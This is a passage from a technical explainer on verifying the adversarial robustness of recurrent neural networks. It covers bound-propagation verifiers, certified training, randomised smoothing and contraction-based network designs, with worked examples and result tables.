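Take the earlier three-step network with a recurrent weight of 0.5 and inputs 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, which answers "positive" if its final state h₃ is above zero. With ε = 0.1, the number that enters the last tanh, y₃ = 0.5h₂ + x₃, lies between 0.123 and 0.465. Over that range tanh curves downwards, so the straight line between its two end points stays below it:

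h₃ ≥ 0.911y₃ + 0.010

Bounding the two earlier tanh functions in the same way and substituting gives

h₃ ≥ 0.194x₁ + 0.454x₂ + 0.911x₃ + 0.018.

At the original inputs, the right side is 0.278. The coefficients add up to 1.559, so changes of up to 0.1 can lower it by at most 0.156. The score therefore stays above 0.12, which certifies the answer. The perturbation that minimises the linear bound is a gradient-sign step.

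The true lowest score at this budget is 0.123, so the bound is almost exact. The search stops at an ε of about 0.171, while the answer changes at about 0.1725. Results for large networks are not this tight.

### Why LSTM gates need planes

An LSTM multiplies uncertain quantities together. Suppose a forget gate f lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the old memory c between 0.5 and 1. Their product lies between 0.2 and 0.6, but using only those two constants would discard how the product depends on f and c. A line can follow one of the two quantities, while a plane can follow both. For example,

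fc ≥ 0.5f + 0.4c − 0.2,

because (f − 0.4)(c − 0.5) cannot be negative.

POPQORN bounds the products σ(v) × z and σ(v) × tanh(z) directly, where v is the number that enters the gate and σ is the sigmoid function. The best bounding planes have no simple formula, so POPQORN searches for them by gradient descent. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a plain network.

### What POPQORN could certify

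Ko and colleagues tested networks that read MNIST digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces, and compared the certified radius with the smallest perturbation found by a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. These are the average L-infinity results for networks with 32 hidden units:

| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Attack's perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 13 |
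| Plain recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 19 |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

When the number of steps increased from 4 to 14, the LSTM's certified radius halved, but the attack needed a larger perturbation. The certificates probably shrank because the bounds got looser, not because the networks became easier to fool. The perturbation sizes found by the attack may also be far from the smallest that would work, since Deka and colleagues' causal sign attack fooled a recurrent digit classifier on most images while changing each pixel by no more than 0.1.

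The method was also slow. On 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 samples took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for those with 14.

POPQORN can also certify one step at a time, with the other inputs fixed. On digits recorded as pen strokes, later points generally had larger certified radii than earlier ones. Ko and colleagues explain that each point is recorded relative to the previous one, so moving an early point affects more of the shape. But Ryou, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for digits cut into seven pieces in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). They attribute it to approximation errors, which pass through more steps when they come from earlier pieces. A small certified radius can therefore mean that the network is sensitive to that step, that the bound is loose there, or both.

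In a test on questions, the words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location. These radii apply to changes in the embeddings, so they don't directly show which replacement words would be safe.

### Why the bounds loosen over time

Each approximation widens the range of a hidden state, and the next step starts from that wider range. The bounds can grow even when the real network shrinks every perturbation. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, illustrate this with interval bounds, the cheapest kind, which store only a lowest and highest value for each number. Their example is a linear network with two state values:

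h_t = 0.6 × (1 1; −1 1) h_{t−1} + (0.5, 0.5) x_t

The matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%, so perturbations of up to ε at every step never move the state by more than 4.7ε. But interval bounds enclose the possible states in an upright box. Each rotation tilts the box, and enclosing the tilted box in a new upright one enlarges it by more than the matrix shrinks it. After t steps, the bound on each state value is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is 93ε after 20 steps and about 23,000ε after 50.

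Trained LSTMs and GRUs have a similar problem. Xie and Alanwar trained them on film reviews and perturbed a single word's embedding at various distances from the end. By 16 steps from the end, the median radius that interval bounds could certify was at least 8,000 times smaller than it was for the last word. From 128 steps on, the bounds certified nothing. Yet in the typical network, the perturbations themselves were shrinking while the interval bounds grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

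Recurrence does not always loosen interval bounds. If the new state depends on the old one only through separate, nonnegative multipliers, as in Mamba, carrying the bounds from one step to the next adds no looseness, though they can still be loose within each step. In Mamba, the certified radius for a single word grew by a factor of 10 to 18 as the word's distance increased from 1 to 1,024 steps, because distant words mattered less.

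### Tighter bounds

Recording which errors are shared can reduce the growth. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) does this with zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a central value plus multiples of common error terms. If a = 1 + 0.1e and b = 2 + 0.1e, where e is any number from −1 to 1, then b − a is exactly 1, whereas intervals would give a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Du and colleagues report larger certified radii than POPQORN's in every case, and generally shorter running times. They also say that POPQORN cannot certify robustness to perturbations of all steps, although Ko and colleagues' derivation already covers that case.

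Ryou and colleagues also used planes as bounds but found them faster. Their verifier, PROVER, samples points on the surface of a gate product, fits a plane by linear programming, and shifts it until it provably lies on one side of the whole surface. A slower version calculates five candidate planes for each bound and uses gradient descent to find the combination that best helps certify the particular input.

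The second version helps because the tightest plane for each gate does not always give the tightest bound for the whole network. In a small worked example, the goal was to prove that the correct class scored higher than the other for every input in a range. The best individual planes proved only that the correct class's score minus the other's was at least −0.11, which is inconclusive. Combined planes proved that this difference was at least 0.01.

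For perturbations of the first of seven steps, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, while the faster version of PROVER took 65 and the slower version took 348. Both versions of PROVER certified larger perturbations than POPQORN did. Longer sequences were harder to certify. When the attacker could change every pixel by 0.01, the slower version certified 91% of correctly classified digits read in four steps, but only 63% of those read in seven.

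Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose the upper and lower planes together, keeping both the volume between them and the surface area of the enclosed shape small. They compared their verifier, DeepPrism, with single-plane PROVER and *RNN-Guard* (2023), another successor to Cert-RNN. The table shows the share of digits certified for one-layer LSTMs with 32 hidden units and ε = 0.012:

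| Steps | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 7 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

This advantage mostly disappears when both DeepPrism and PROVER combine several planes. Dividing the surface more finely helped more. For a two-layer LSTM with ε = 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20% of digits with four triangular regions and 64% with sixteen rectangles, but its running time rose from 22 to 38 seconds.

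The perturbation budgets certified for speech are far smaller than those of real attacks. Ryou and colleagues certified 86% of spoken digits with the faster version of PROVER at −90 decibels, where the perturbation's peak is about 1/32,000 of the speech's peak. For speech at full volume, that is roughly the smallest change a 16-bit recording can store. The unmodified speech attack in Yang and colleagues' tests had a peak about 500 times as large. On a harder task with 35 spoken words, Lin and colleagues certified 46% of recordings at −100 decibels and only 3% at −80.

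*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) tries to certify samples that POPQORN-style bounds narrowly fail to certify. The method picks an influential neuron whose input range includes zero, splits that range in two, and calculates tighter bounds for each part. The sample is certified if both parts pass. For a tanh network with 64 hidden units that reads CIFAR-10 images as sequences, splitting certified 30 of 50 such samples with 8 steps, but only 4 of 50 with 32 steps. Even for the certified samples, the improvement may be small, since the test budgets rose in increments of 0.001 and a sample counted if it passed at the first value where the original method had failed.

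Other methods avoid following every step one by one. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses properties of the hidden state that hold throughout a run to reduce the task to a simpler one without recurrence. Jacoby and colleagues report speedups of orders of magnitude, but Ryou and colleagues note that the method does not handle LSTMs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) calculates a single limit on how strongly a network can amplify any input change. On a simulated system of water tanks, the limit stayed reasonably tight as sequences got longer.

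### Training a network to be certifiable

Loose bounds are less of a problem if training makes the network easier to bound. Interval-bound training calculates the worst scores that the interval bounds allow and adds the corresponding loss to the ordinary loss. Unlike adversarial training, this penalises every perturbation in the budget, including those that an attack would miss. It also penalises impossible outcomes that the loose bounds fail to rule out, which can reduce accuracy.

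Xie and Alanwar used this method on film reviews, allowing the attacker to replace any word with one of up to eight similar words. Ordinary models were 86% to 91% accurate, but the researchers could not certify any review for them. Interval-bound training made certificates possible, although in a first study the certificates for Mamba and a simplified GRU (minGRU) failed when a very long text preceded the review.

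The cause was memory that changes too slowly for its effect to show up during training. In these models, a state value that keeps a fraction a of its old content at each step multiplies new input by about 1 − a. With a = 0.9999, a constant perturbation reaches only 5% of its eventual effect within 512 words, the maximum length in training. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the memory slower, although the perturbation still accumulates over a longer text.

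Xie and Alanwar's remedy was to calculate a bound that holds however many times a passage is repeated before the review, and to train on that bound. They also limited the memory's time constant to 512, so that a stored value fades to 37% of its original size within roughly 512 words. The resulting minGRU model was 83.7% accurate and was certified robust to any number of repetitions on 72.2% of reviews, only 2.8 points below the share certified without any preceding text. The same remedy reduced Mamba's accuracy by an average of 9.9 points, with large differences between training runs.

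These certificates cover word replacements in the review and in a particular repeated passage, but not every possible long text. When the preceding text could contain any sequence of words from a set of just eight, the trained models had no certificates.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the hidden state altogether. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 size below

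R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16.

The formula is the same for an LSTM and an image classifier, and no approximation error builds up from step to step. But it limits the L2 norm of the perturbation over the whole sequence, and for a given ε, a gradient-sign perturbation has a larger norm on a longer input. For an input with 100 values, an R of 1.16 covers every sign perturbation with an ε below 0.116. For a recording with 96,000 values, the same R covers only those with an ε below about 0.004.

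The defender also has to estimate p from samples. If the network gives the same answer on all 1,000 noisy copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which limits R to 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to only 3.81σ. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the computing time this sampling takes as the method's main weakness. More noise increases R for a given p, but it also makes the network less accurate, which tends to lower p.

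For time series, *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) proposes combining smoothing with an ensemble. Averaging several models makes predictions vary less under noise, which can raise the lower bound on p. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts smoothing to a distance that measures how much of a signal moves and how far, rather than how much each step changes.

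Streams need a different guarantee because one altered reading can affect many predictions. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) derives certificates for models that use a fixed number of recent inputs. The certificates guarantee a minimum average performance over the whole stream, however long it is, but they don't guarantee any individual prediction, so an attacker might still cause an error at a critical moment.

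### Networks designed to limit growth

A designer can also build the network so that perturbations fade. Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the hidden state as changing in continuous time and divide its motion into a linear part and a nonlinear one:

dh/dt = Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b)

The state is stable if the linear part pulls states together faster than the nonlinear part can push them apart. For example, if the state is a single number, with A = −2 and W = U = 1, the difference between two states that receive the same input shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. An input perturbation of up to ε then never moves the state by more than ε. For larger networks, it is sufficient that every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A is below −‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

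Erichson and colleagues used stability conditions to guide how they constructed the matrices. Their network outperformed other recurrent units on several image, language and speech tasks, so the design did not obviously reduce accuracy. It was also less sensitive to input changes than other continuous-time networks, but they judged this from the curvature of the loss, which does not guarantee that any particular answer will withstand every allowed perturbation. "Lipschitz" means only that amplification has some finite limit, which may be large.

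*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise to the hidden states during training and shows that this favours stable dynamics and larger gaps between the correct class and the others. Noise can even stabilise a system that would otherwise grow. For example, if a state grows at a rate of 0.1 and receives random shocks proportional to its size with a strength of 0.5, its typical long-run growth rate is 0.1 − 0.5²/2 = −0.025, so it shrinks. In experiments, the trained networks resisted various input perturbations better, but this too does not prove robustness to every allowed perturbation.

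A contracting network has a stricter property, since any two runs with the same inputs converge, whatever their starting states. This alone does not make it robust. The network h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + 100x_t is contracting, but changing one input by 0.01 moves the state by 1. The designer also needs a limit γ on the amplification from inputs to outputs. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) defines it by requiring, for every pair of input sequences with the same starting state, that

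Σ_t |change in output|² ≤ γ² × Σ_t |change in input|².

A known γ gives a certificate for any input. If the correct class leads by m, no perturbation with a total L2 size below m/(√2 × γ) can change the answer. With γ = 2 and a lead of 0.5, the limit is 0.177 in total, or 0.0177 per step if the attacker changes all 100 steps of a one-channel series equally.

*A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to train networks with a guaranteed γ. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) notes that such training seemed to improve robustness and performance on new data. It adds that earlier methods were limited to small networks because they had to satisfy a set of matrix inequalities at every iteration.

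Contraction shortens a network's memory, as Pascanu and colleagues' argument about small recurrent weights implies. Xie and Alanwar's certified models with a time-constant limit of 512 words retained no detectable information about a review after 4,096 neutral words. On a separate task that required long memory, only a limit of 2,048, twice the span to be remembered, preserved the certificates for any number of repetitions while keeping memory performance within 5 points of ordinary interval-bound training.
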